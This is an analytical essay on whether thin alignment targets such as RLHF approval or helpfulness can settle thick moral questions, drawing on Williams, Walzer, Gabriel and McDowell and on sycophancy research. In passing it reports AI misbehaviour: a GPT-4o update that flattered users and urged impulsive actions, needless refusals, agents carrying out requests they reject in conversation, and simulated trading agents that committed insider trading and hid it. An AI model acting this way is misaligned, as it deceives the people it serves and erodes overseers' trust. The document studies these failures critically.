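# Whether narrow alignment objectives can handle thick, value-laden questions

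## What do "thin" and "thick" mean, and which alignment objectives are narrow?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people want them to. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, splits it into a technical part, which is getting a machine to reliably act on values or principles, and a normative part, which is deciding what those values or principles should be. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, raised the worry behind both parts in 1960. He warned that people who give a task to a machine they cannot easily interfere with should make sure its purpose is the one they really want.

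An alignment objective is what developers train or instruct a system to aim at. Many common objectives are easy to state or measure, such as approval from the people who rate a model's answers, obedience to instructions, and harmlessness. Critics argue that objectives this simple cannot settle questions about dignity, cruelty, loyalty or a good life, where the answer depends heavily on context and informed people disagree.

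*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives an example of such a question. A user tells a chatbot that she is a Christian girl considering an abortion and asks, "what should I do?"

Suppose the developer has told the chatbot to be helpful and harmless. These are two of the three traits (the other is honesty) that researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, proposed for language models in 2021. The instruction rules out some answers, such as mockery or directions for a dangerous home remedy, but it allows many others. When Klingefjord and colleagues interviewed Americans about this question, some wanted the chatbot to encourage the girl to make her own choice without pushing any agenda. Others wanted it to help her find wiser, more experienced people in her life who could give her perspective. Someone who prefers the first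 answer may fear that the second sends her to the people she is most frightened of telling, while someone who prefers the second may think that the first leaves her alone with the decision. Each can call their own answer helpful and the other harmful, so the instruction doesn't determine which answer the chatbot should give.

Developers usually do more than give a model an instruction. A language model begins as a system that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Predicting text well doesn't make its answers good, so developers train it further. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People, usually paid contractors, compare several answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number that roughly estimates how much the contractors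 would have liked it. The developer then adjusts the chatbot by trial and error until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly. In a variant called constitutional AI, a language model does much of the comparing, guided by a short list of written principles. Under RLHF, the girl gets the kind of answer that scored well, and nobody has to have explained what made it good.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 alignment papers and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Some of this is unsurprising given how the researchers chose the papers. They started with four famous papers from the line of work that produced RLHF, then drew their sample from later papers that cite them, none newer than 2024. A search that started elsewhere might have found more variety. Still, the habit is hardly a fringe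 one, since each of the four papers has more than a thousand citations.

### Where the words come from

Critics call such targets thin and ask for something thicker. They take these terms from three sources, and the contrast between thin and thick is different in each.

The oldest of these senses comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea of thick description, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973). Ryle imagines two boys, each rapidly closing and opening his right eye. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy makes the same movement to ridicule the wink, and may practise it first in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement every time, and a thin description covers only that movement. A thick description includes what the boy is doing, such as twitching, signalling, mocking or rehearsing.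 To give one, an observer has to know what the boy intends and that, among these people, a wink is a signal. Geertz thought that ethnography, the description of how a people live, consists of thick description even at the level of its basic data.

A thick description in Ryle's or Geertz's sense need not evaluate anything, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out. A thin description of the girl's message is that someone typed a sentence into a chat window. A thick description might be that a believer is asking for permission, or finding out whether the machine will condemn her, or trying out the words she will have to use with her mother. A chatbot that cannot tell these apart will probably answer badly, but telling them apart is not the same as judging what she ought to do.

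The philosopher Bernard Williams used "thick" to describe a kind of evaluative concept in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He complained that moral philosophers had concentrated on the most general concepts, such as good, right and ought, and had neglected more specific ones, such as treachery, brutality, courage and gratitude, which he called thick. Thick concepts are "action-guiding" because, when one applies, it often gives somebody a reason to do something, though other reasons may outweigh it. They are also "guided by the world", in that whether people apply them correctly depends on how things stand. *Williams on Ethics Knowledge and Reflection* gives the example of infidelity. Accusing someone of infidelity is a criticism, but the accuser has to withdraw it if it turns out that the accused never broke any relevant agreement. Thin concepts carry much less description. A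 selfish act has to involve someone putting themselves ahead of others, but an act can be bad in any number of ways.

The definition is imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that moral realists, who believe there are objective facts about right and wrong, will say that the world guides the use of "right" and "wrong" too. Philosophers also dispute whether a thick concept is just a description with a thin verdict attached, which matters to anyone hoping to write the concept down as a rule. For most purposes, though, the contrast is clear enough to use. The girl asks her question with "should", one of the thinnest words in English. She and the people around her would argue in thick terms about whether ending the pregnancy would betray her faith, whether continuing it would be brave or reckless, whether her family would be cruel, and whether a given reply is tactful or cowardly.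 A thick question is one whose answer depends on applying concepts like these in a particular setting, and on which informed people disagree.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer (1994), in *Thick and Thin*, draws a different contrast, between a thin moral minimum that people share across societies and the thick, fuller moralities they live by at home. His example is television news from Prague in 1989, which showed marchers carrying signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Walzer knew little of their culture but understood the signs at once. The marchers wanted an end to lies from their leaders, to arbitrary arrests and to the privileges of the party elite. If they had gone on to design a health service or a school system, they would have drawn on their own history and argued among themselves, and people in other countries would not have had to agree with the result.

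Walzer makes two points that people who borrow his terms tend to miss. First, thin does not mean shallow, since few things matter more to people than truth and justice in the minimal sense. Second, morality is "thick from the beginning", rather than built by each society on a universal minimum. The thin part appears separately only on special occasions, such as a confrontation with tyranny, and anyone who tries to write it down uses the language of a particular local morality. If Walzer is right, a developer who writes "avoid harm" in the hope of being neutral is still using the language of a particular morality, even if many other people understand it.

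These contrasts can classify the same thing differently. Brutality is one of Williams's standard examples of a thick concept, but Walzer places the rejection of brutality in thin morality because outsiders recognise it immediately. Both are right in their own terms, since Williams was asking how much a concept describes and Walzer was asking how widely an understanding is shared.

Writers on alignment often run the senses together. Smart and colleagues credit anthropology, especially Geertz, with a distinction between thick and thin conceptions of values, though Geertz's own distinction was about describing what people do. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) combine the senses deliberately in *Full-Stack Alignment*, where they propose "thick models of value" and say that they draw on both thick concepts and thick description. They want to avoid two kinds of thinness. A ranking of options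 is thin because it carries no information about why people hold the preference or what it means socially. A document in ordinary language can be full of description and still be thin, in their view, if its writers haven't committed to any account of what values are or how they fit together. That last sense of "thin" is very different from anything in Williams, and a critic who uses it is making a different complaint.

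### Six things an AI could aim at

The discussion so far has grouped approval, obedience and harmlessness together. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets, and discusses them mostly for the simple case of one person and one AI. Each would have the chatbot handle the girl's question differently.

The most literal target is *instructions*, meaning the AI does what its user tells it. The usual warning is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got his wish. Gabriel's modern example is an AI trained to score points in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The girl has asked a question rather than given an instruction, and the literal response is a yes or no based on only two facts about her.

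Aiming at *intentions* is better. The chatbot has to work out what she wants from the exchange: the address of a clinic, reassurance, an argument against, or someone to think aloud with. Gabriel considers this worthwhile but hard, because it may require understanding the culture and institutions that give people's words their implied meaning. In effect, it requires thick description. But people can intend things that are misinformed or wrong, and sometimes they have not formed an intention at all, which may be why this user is asking.

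With *revealed preferences*, the AI acts on the preferences a person's behaviour shows. Behaviour reflects only the choices people have faced, so it gives little guidance on rare and serious ones, and the girl may never have faced anything like this. Gabriel also has deeper objections. People choose things that harm them. People who have had little learn to lower their expectations, so a girl who has always deferred to others may show a preference for deferring. People also have preferences about each other's private conduct, so if the chatbot counted everybody's preferences, her neighbours' opinions of her sex life would affect the answer she gets.

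*Informed preferences* are the ones she would have if she were rational and knew the facts. This target would make a difference if she were wrong about the medical risks or the law, for example. But the chatbot still could not use it to determine what a fully informed Christian girl wants, because fully informed Christians disagree about abortion. On the view Gabriel takes from David Hume, a well-informed person who thinks clearly could have almost any goal. Other philosophers hold that we can also use reason to work out which goals are worth having, but they disagree about which ones.

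Gabriel's fifth candidate is the person's *interests*, or what is objectively good for her. Most accounts of well-being include health, security, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth, and a chatbot that aimed to promote all of these would at least not push her towards harming herself. But in her case they may conflict. The choice that protects her education may mean losing the congregation she grew up in. Gabriel also observes that a target of this kind needs a further principle about whose interests count, and much of the disagreement about abortion is over whether a fetus's interests do.

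The remaining target is *values*, meaning that the AI does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Gabriel favours this family of targets, partly because a set of principles can combine the others. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, lets people do as they wish unless they harm someone else. But it doesn't settle the girl's case, because one side says that abortion harms someone else and the other side denies it. Gabriel acknowledges this problem. Other principles include giving priority to the worst-off, acting as a compassionate and wise person would, and sustaining the bonds between people, and these can recommend quite different replies. Gabriel sees the task as finding a fair way to choose principles among people who will go on disagreeing, which is as much a procedural and political problem as a technical one.

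Each target on the list takes in more of what matters to the girl than the one before it, but more of the answer also depends on judgements that people contest. Even the thickest target therefore doesn't solve the problem. The early targets are attractive because they depend less on such judgements, so a developer can check, for example, whether a chatbot followed an instruction.

Gabriel's distinction between minimalist and maximalist conceptions of alignment also explains why someone might stop early on purpose. The minimalist conception ties AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoids unsafe outcomes, while the maximalist one seeks the correct or best scheme of values for a whole society or the world. A minimalist can say that the chatbot's only job is to avoid harming the girl. Gabriel replies that a system can be safe and reliable and still fall far short of what people want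 from it. His terms resemble Walzer's but have different meanings. Walzer's maximal morality belongs to one society, while Gabriel's maximalist seeks values that could hold for everyone. A chatbot faithful to the thick morality of the girl's own church would therefore be maximal only in Walzer's sense.

### Three ways to be narrow

"Narrow" can therefore be a complaint about several features of an alignment objective, and an objective can have one of them without the others.

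An alignment objective can be narrow in its *vocabulary*, when its terms are too general to guide anyone. An extreme case comes from Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. One statement with wide support was "The AI should always do the right thing". Everyone can vote for that because it leaves open what the right thing is, which is also why it is no use to the girl. Helpfulness and harmlessness give somewhat more guidance. "Harmful" is more specific than "bad", because it implies that somebody ends up worse off, but it leaves open who, and by what standard. Honesty, the third of Anthropic's traits, works much like Williams's thick concepts and gives the chatbot something definite to do, such as not inventing medical risks to steer her. The charge of thin vocabulary is therefore fair against some of the standard objectives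 and weak against others.

An objective can also be narrow in *what it measures*. A developer could ask contractors to look for tact, mercy and respect for the girl's faith, which are all thick terms, but record only which answer they preferred. Two contractors might choose the same reply, one because it left the decision to her and the other because it mentioned her pastor, and the data would show only that they agreed. Edelman and colleagues trace the same loss through whole institutions. A person's wish for meaningful connection becomes a measure of engagement on a social media platform, then a count of daily users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue in the market.

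Objectives also differ in *whose interests they count*. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, note that most technical discussion imagines one AI serving one human operator. They argue instead for social value alignment, in which AI systems embody principles that the people whose lives they affect would widely endorse. In the girl's case, those people might include her partner and her parents, and arguably everyone else who will put a similar question to the same chatbot. Whose interests count is separate from whose judgement the developer asks for. Contractors can rate an answer with the whole of society in mind, but Klingefjord and colleagues describe them, in RLHF as practised, as a small group of paid workers following the instructions of an even smaller group of employees.

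Fixing one kind of narrowness may not fix the others. Act utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness, counts every sentient creature but measures only happiness. A chatbot that the girl's church built on its own teaching could use rich moral language and record the reasons for its judgements, yet give no weight to anyone outside the congregation. A company that put her question to a million people from every country would hear from far more of those with a stake in the answer. But if they could only click on the reply they preferred, the company would still have only a score to train on.

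## What is the argument against thin objectives?

*Thin Alignment Can't Solve Thick Problems*, a short essay posted in 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, argues against thin objectives. The author starts from Williams's distinction between thin and thick concepts. Developers train and test their models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which the author considers thin. People live by thick concepts such as loyalty, cruelty and bravery, which get their meaning from particular practices and histories. The author also counts privacy and accountability as thick concepts, which are more central to AI ethics than to human virtue, and complains that institutions keep demanding them while hardly anyone trains or tests models for them.

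The author thinks that benchmarks for honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness are necessary but cover only a small part of ethical life. In the author's account, they check whether a model avoided stating a falsehood, avoided causing detectable harm, and helped complete a defined task, respectively.

To explain why this matters, the author cites Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, German philosophers who argued in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947) that modern reason had become instrumental. They meant that people had become very good at controlling and optimising things but had lost track of what the control was for. The author thinks RLHF builds this fault into AI systems. Similarly, a writer assessed only by approval ratings would soon learn that a pleasant falsehood does better than an unwelcome truth. Integrity stops some people from lying for approval, but it is a thick concept, and the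 author concludes that a model trained only against thin concepts cannot develop it.

The positive part of the argument draws on Hannah Arendt and Axel Honneth. On the author's reading, Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958) bases ethical and political life on speech and action among different people rather than on usefulness. Honneth's *Freedom's Right* (2011) bases social justice on recognition rather than the satisfaction of preferences. This difference would matter to the Christian girl who asks a chatbot whether to have an abortion. A chatbot could satisfy her preferences by telling her whatever she hoped to hear. Recognising her would presumably mean treating the decision as hers and her faith as more than an obstacle to it.

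The argument depends most on Williams. Adorno and Horkheimer's complaint applies to any system trained by optimisation, including one trained to be loyal or kind, so by itself it gives no reason to prefer thick targets. Honneth does give a reason to doubt that satisfying preferences is enough, but only if one accepts much of his theory.

The author blames thin objectives for four failures. Models flatter their users. They refuse harmless requests. They object to unethical requests in conversation but carry them out when working as agents, which take actions with software tools. They also handle moral dilemmas badly. In the experiment the author cites, simulated trading agents committed insider trading to save their firm and then hid it.

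### The argument in steps

The essay moves quickly between philosophy and engineering and never lists its premises. A reconstruction might run like this:

1. A target guides a system only through the distinctions that its words express or its measure detects.
2. Thick questions turn on distinctions that thin targets neither express nor detect.
3. Several incompatible answers to a thick question therefore satisfy a thin target equally well.
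4. The system gives one of those answers anyway, so something other than the target picks it, and often nobody chose what that something would be.

The first premise is almost a truism, but a one-word instruction can convey more than the word itself does. When a developer tells a language model to be harmless, the effect depends on the great deal that the model has learned about harm from its training text. A supporter of the argument can accept this, because the model's interpretation of the word then determines the answer, not anything the developer decided.

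Dignity illustrates the second premise. For followers of Immanuel Kant, Rathje (2024) writes in *Learning When Not to Measure*, a person has a value beyond measure, which no quantity of anything else can replace. Deciding how to distribute money or medical supplies, by contrast, requires comparing amounts. Rathje worries that a model trained on human feedback may apply this second kind of reasoning where the first belongs. Rathje does not test this hypothesis, but the worry is understandable because a score puts all answers on one scale. An answer that trades a person's life for other people's convenience gets a number like any other answer, and a low number could mean that an answer is morally outrageous or merely dull.

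There is some evidence for the last two steps. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) asked how often a list of principles settles which of two answers is better. They used two public datasets in which people had compared pairs of chatbot answers, mostly for safety, and had GPT-4o judge each pair against 21 principles, one at a time. In 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. In some of the others, no principle favoured either answer. The people comparing the answers had to choose one even when the principles conflicted or favoured neither.

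One of those datasets came from Anthropic, whose researchers "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what helpful and harmful meant. They hoped that data from a large and varied crowd would work as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They deliberately left the words open to interpretation, so nobody decided in advance what meanings the crowdworkers would give them.

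### Three complaints that are easy to confuse

The phrase "equally well" in the third step is true of many instructions. Telling a chatbot to be helpful and harmless, for example, permits several answers to the girl. But the phrase rarely applies to a reward model, which seldom gives two answers exactly the same score. Under RLHF, either the reply that leaves the decision to the girl or the reply that sends her to someone wiser will score higher. Training will favour that reply, so the target determines the answer, perhaps for a reason that has nothing to do with her.

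The argument therefore contains at least two complaints, and the essay comes close to a third. The *openness* complaint is that the target leaves the answer undetermined. The *proxy* complaint is that the target determines an answer but tracks the wrong thing, as an approval rating does when it rewards a pleasant falsehood. The *legitimacy* complaint, which the essay approaches in criticising Collective Constitutional AI, is that the people who set the target had no right to set it for everyone else. The author calls that public vote on a chatbot's principles valiant but objects that looking for common ground discards contentious principles, however much they matter to the minority who hold them. The author credits the sociologist Alondra Nelson with using the term "thick alignment" since 2023. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with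 Alondra Nelson*, she places the issue within a society-wide effort to secure human values.

The complaints against thin objectives call for different remedies. If the target is too open, the developer can specify more or decide who fills the gaps. If the target is a bad proxy, the developer needs a better measure, and more detailed instructions may not help. If the wrong people set the target, even a perfect measure of their wishes won't help. The complaints also require different evidence. A researcher can test for openness by checking whether incompatible answers comply with the same instruction, and can test a proxy by optimising for it and seeing what gets worse, but no experiment on a model can show whether a company had the right to set the target.

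### Is honesty thin?

Honesty, one of the three standard targets, is an odd concept to call thin because it behaves like one of Williams's thick concepts. The author partly concedes this in a footnote that lists honesty with fairness and care among the virtues relevant to both humans and AI. If honesty is thick, the charge that developers use only thin concepts looks false.

The best reply is that the thinness comes from how the objective is measured. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a eulogy for his father, who was generous to his neighbours and violent at home. A draft that mentions only the generosity contains no false sentence, so it passes the kind of benchmark the author describes. But the man's sisters could disagree about whether the draft is honest, with one calling it tactful and the other calling it a lie, and a test for false sentences can't settle their disagreement.

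I think this reply works, but it changes the argument.

If the problem is in the measure, replacing "honesty" with "integrity" in the instructions achieves little while the developer still trains on the same ratings. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) suggests how ratings might lose the distinction. People may mark an answer down because it is wrong or because it made them uncomfortable, and a single reward mixes the two. A model trained on that reward could learn to avoid discomfort as well as error. This mechanism is a proposal and not yet a finding, but it shows that the argument against thin objectives now depends mainly on the complaint about proxies.

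### What causes sycophancy?

The essay's main example of the proxy complaint is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. In the best-known case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. Some testers had noticed before the launch that the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but the good ratings from users in trials did not reflect this, and the company went ahead.

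*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives when training on preferences has this effect. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developer optimises, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model is equally likely to agree or to correct her. If agreeing always earns one more point of reward, the chance of agreement rises from 50 per cent to about 73 per cent when β is 1, and to about 88 per cent when β is 2. If the model was already almost certain to correct her, mild optimisation barely changes the chance of agreement.

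The extra reward for agreeing comes from the people who compare answers. The usual statistical model treats the difference between two answers' rewards as the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If raters favour agreement on average, measured in those log-odds, answers that agree with the user get higher rewards on average. Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake.

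Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour sycophantic replies. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

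Other research suggests that much of the problem begins before preference training. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and then train it on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage, using three tests of sycophancy. After fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92 per cent of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the test using requests for personal advice, the models scored between 41 and 53 per cent before fine-tuning and between 75 and 84 per cent after it. Preference training then changed those scores by at most four points.

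*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) finds that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. The first is giving weight to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Models do this before any fine-tuning, and already give more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. The second is abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models that had not been fine-tuned mostly kept their answers, while every later version gave them up more often. In one family of models, this was worst right after fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In another, it grew at every stage.

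These results weaken the essay's explanation without refuting it. Both teams mainly studied models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and Yao and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions. Yang and colleagues point out that many of the example answers used in fine-tuning were written by larger models that had learned from preferences, so some of the sycophancy may come from that earlier training. Still, the claim that approval scores are the root of sycophancy is too strong. Shapira and colleagues show that these scores can make it worse, but a developer who replaced the score with something richer and kept the same example answers might still end up with most of the sycophancy.

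The word "sycophantic" poses a further difficulty. It is a thick concept, since it both describes and condemns, and the tests for it are thinner than the concept. One measure in the advice test used by Yang and colleagues counts a reply as sycophantic if it avoids direct guidance. A chatbot that encouraged the girl to make her own choice, as some of the Americans interviewed about her question wanted, could be counted as sycophantic on that measure. People disagree about questions like whether that reply would be respectful or spineless.

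Some of the essay's other failures support this argument better than others. Needless refusals fit the complaint about proxies, because a refusal rarely causes detectable harm, so a test for harm will miss it. It is harder to blame thin objectives for the agents that carry out requests they would reject in conversation. They apply a standard in one setting but not the other, which looks like a failure to meet the objective rather than a fault in it. Likewise, the insider traders who hid what they had done fail even the thinnest test of honesty.

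### Would a thicker measure do better?

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If this ruins approval scores, it should also threaten scores for tact or dignity. The essay's author admits this and worries that turning thick values into metrics could also strip out their nuance and encourage models to merely appear compliant.

The author offers two replies. One is that developers need some kind of measure to build and evaluate AI, and thin measures are easier to game, so avoiding thick ones would probably make matters worse. The need for measures is hard to deny. It is also plausible that thin ones are easier to game, since it might be easier for a chatbot to win a thumbs-up than to convince a careful judge that it had been tactful. But a richer measure can also go wrong in more ways. Shapira and colleagues consider one modest improvement, subtracting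 a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. This requires detecting agreement, which is surely easier than detecting respect for someone's dignity. Even so, agreement is often implicit, or a matter of which facts an answer selects, and they warn that training against an imperfect detector risks exploiting its systematic errors.

The other reply is that having many values protects against Goodhart's law. The author argues that pure optimisation becomes impossible if no value ranks above the rest and there is no correct balance between them. This is true only if the developer never combines the values. Standard reinforcement learning requires a single reward, so a developer who measures honesty, mercy and loyalty separately will usually add up the scores using some set of weights. Those weights effectively rank the values, and the system can optimise the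 total. The GPT-4o update is a warning because OpenAI was combining several signals, and adding one more weakened the influence of the main one.

The author might answer that the weights should vary from person to person. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* similarly says that no single default could capture every preference among the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. Varying the weights would avoid imposing one ranking on everybody, but a system could still exploit the errors in each person's score, and one fitted closely to a user's values might be very good at flattering that user.

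The author has a more promising suggestion, which is that developers should treat metrics as "scaffolds, not substitutes", let people override and challenge the system, and build systems that are aware of their own moral uncertainty. Developers could go further by keeping some tests on thick questions out of training and using them only to check the result. This would reduce the effect of Goodhart's law but not eliminate it, because a company that releases whichever version scores best is still selecting for the score.

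### Is it a fault to leave an answer open?

The complaint that thin objectives leave thick questions open assumes that a good objective would settle them, which many people would not want. Laws and constitutions use broad words partly because their writers cannot foresee every case. A chatbot that serves people of many faiths might do well to have no fixed view on abortion, and could leave such questions to the people asking them.

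A target that settled everything could also go badly wrong. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, imagines that philosophers discover the correct moral theory and engineers build it into every robot. A family sends its robot out for the weekly shopping, but it never returns because it has gone to dig wells and hand out medical supplies. Under the theory, a robot with the choice should help those in greatest need before running errands for the comfortable. Baum argues that moral agreement would not remove the conflict between morality and other things people expect of a machine, such as doing what its user asked.

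The best defence of the complaint is that the problem is how the gaps get filled. Judges also apply broad principles that conflict, but they give reasons, other courts can review their decisions, and precedents build up slowly enough for people to correct them. A contractor comparing two chatbot answers usually records only which one they preferred. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws the same comparison and concludes that developers should structure ambiguity rather than try to eliminate it, so that outsiders can trace and criticise the judgements that resolve it.

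Buyl and colleagues offer some evidence that these judgements need scrutiny. Where their principles agreed on the better answer, the people who labelled Anthropic's data chose the other one 28.9 per cent of the time, and the figure for the second dataset was 14.4 per cent. The researchers call this arbitrariness, which may be harsh. The labellers were not working from those 21 principles, and GPT-4o decided which answer each principle favoured, so some of the disagreement may reflect GPT-4o's mistakes or a reasonable difference of opinion. But nobody can tell from the labels why the labellers disagreed with the principles, which is a problem even if the labellers were right.

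Buyl and colleagues expect mixed results from adding principles, the obvious way to leave less open. A new principle can give guidance on pairs of answers where the old ones gave none, but it can also conflict with the old ones. More specific principles conflict less, but each applies to fewer cases. Either way, somebody still has to decide the remaining cases. To answer the objection that thin objectives leave too much open, a developer has to let people find out who decided those cases and why.

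## Can a thick concept be replaced by a rule?

A developer might hope to leave fewer cases undecided by defining the important words. The developer would list the features that make an act cruel and add that acts with those features are bad, instead of just telling a chatbot not to be cruel. Anyone who disliked one of the chatbot's verdicts could then look up the rule behind it. Many philosophers doubt that such a list is possible, for reasons that long predate chatbots.

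Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare, two leading moral philosophers of the mid-twentieth century, treated a thick concept as a compound of two separable parts, a description and an evaluation. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* explains that, on their view, a speaker who applies a thick term to something says that it has certain purely descriptive qualities, and approves or disapproves of it because of them. Both were non-cognitivists, which means roughly that they thought value judgements express attitudes or prescriptions and don't state facts. "Cruel" seems to state a fact and express an attitude at once, so they assigned these to separate parts of its meaning.

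The descriptive part of "cruel" is hard to define. The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen suggests something like "taking enjoyment in causing others to suffer", which fits kicking a dog for fun. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* repeats Margaret Little's list of cruel acts, which also includes teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party. A person who forgets an invitation isn't enjoying the suffering this causes. Defining cruelty simply as causing pain would make every spinal tap cruel, since the doctor causes pain by pushing a needle into the patient's lower back.

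The developer could make an exception for pain that benefits the sufferer. The spinal tap would then not count as cruel, but drawing bone marrow from a willing donor would, because the donor gets no medical benefit. An exception for pain that the sufferer agreed to would cover the donor too, but it would also excuse students who humiliate a lonely newcomer if he went along with it because he wanted friends. The natural fix is to define cruelty as causing needless or undeserved suffering, or to say that the newcomer's agreement was not fair. But "needless", "undeserved" and "fair" are evaluative words, so the description would no longer be neutral.

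### McDowell's outsider

A few failed definitions don't prove that no definition can succeed. John McDowell argued for that stronger claim in 1981 by asking what an outsider could learn.

McDowell argued that no neutral description picks out exactly the cruel acts, so "cruel" doesn't split into a description and a verdict in the way that Hare needed. If it did, a visitor who had no idea why anyone minds cruelty could learn the description alone, sort new cases as competent speakers do, and notice when she had made a mistake. McDowell thought that no such visitor could manage this. If she were told that it is cruel to kick the dog, tease the sensitive colleague or leave a friend off the guest list, she might then be asked about a man who reads his late mother's diary aloud at her funeral. This resembles leaving the friend off the guest list, because somebody may go home hurt. It also resembles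 the spinal tap, because the man may have a serious purpose and it will soon be over. Without some idea of why cruelty matters, the visitor can't tell which resemblance counts.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Williams accepted McDowell's argument but thought that an anthropologist could learn to use a word like "chaste" without sharing the local values, by grasping its point in imagination. An atheist can presumably learn to use "blasphemous" similarly, by imagining what it would be like to hold something sacred. If so, an AI could apply a community's concepts without sharing the community's values, if it had some working grasp of what the community cares about.

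McDowell's argument has to rule out more than dictionary definitions. Chemists had to discover that "water" and "H2O" apply to the same stuff, and cruel acts might likewise share a neutral feature that no ordinary speaker could name. A visitor who found that feature could use it to pick out cruel acts. McDowell's defenders deny that any such feature exists, a claim that philosophers call shapelessness. The main evidence for shapelessness is the intuition, which many philosophers share, that the visitor would fail. But this intuition is a prediction about what somebody could learn, and it could be wrong.

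### Parts without a recipe

A philosopher can accept everything McDowell says about the visitor and still hold that thick concepts have separable parts. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka do this by making the evaluation help determine where the concept applies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that calling a distribution "just" means that it is good, and that certain features of how it shares things out make any distribution with those features good. The definition doesn't name the features. A visitor who doesn't know what makes such distributions good could therefore learn that this kind of justice concerns distributions and still not know which ones are just. Similarly, "cruel" might mean "bad because of something about how the act involves another's suffering", without specifying what that something is.

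On their analysis, a courageous act is good and involves accepting harm, or a risk of harm, for the sake of goods that outweigh it. Both conditions require value judgements. Running into a burning house to save a child fits the analysis but doing so to save a hat does not, and only a judgement about what children and hats are worth explains the difference. Brent Kyle suggests a shorter analysis, that courage is being true to a good cause despite risk, but many reckless acts would also fit it.

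These analyses answer McDowell, but they don't help the developer much. A rule against acts that are bad because of how they involve suffering still requires the chatbot to determine which ways of involving suffering make an act bad, and that was the original difficulty.

Simon Blackburn and Väyrynen question whether the evaluation is part of the word's meaning. Blackburn points out that "frugal" is usually a compliment but becomes a criticism when said of someone whose main job is providing hospitality. Väyrynen holds that speakers normally take the evaluation for granted, because everyone knows that most people who use the word hold that opinion. On this view, someone who calls a show lewd is mainly saying what sort of show it was, and the disapproval is in the background. This would explain how a person can say, without contradiction, that the carnival was fun but not lewd, and that she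 hopes for a lewder one next year.

Ordinary usage gives some support to both sides of the dispute over whether evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning. Calling an act cruel and then adding that it wasn't bad in any way sounds like a contradiction, as it should if badness is part of what "cruel" means. When researchers asked ordinary speakers about sentences that take back an evaluation this directly, the speakers also found them odd. But people who dislike the word "chaste" avoid it even in "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?", neither of which says that she is. If praise were simply part of what the word asserts, a denial or a question ought to remove it. Väyrynen, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry and is a party to the dispute, also reports Kyle's reply that people who think nothing deserves to be called chaste will avoid the question because asking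 it suggests that Isolde might deserve it.

Väyrynen also replies to the argument about the visitor. "Painful" is plausibly a descriptive word, yet it may be impossible to say what all pains have in common without using the concept of pain, and how painful an experience was depends on how one weighs its intensity against its length. So "cruel" may be hard to define for reasons that have nothing to do with values. Neither Väyrynen nor McDowell offers the developer a short rule, but if Väyrynen is right, an AI could in principle learn where "cruel" applies without grasping what is bad about cruelty, which McDowell's view rules out.

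### Concepts that people may be right to refuse

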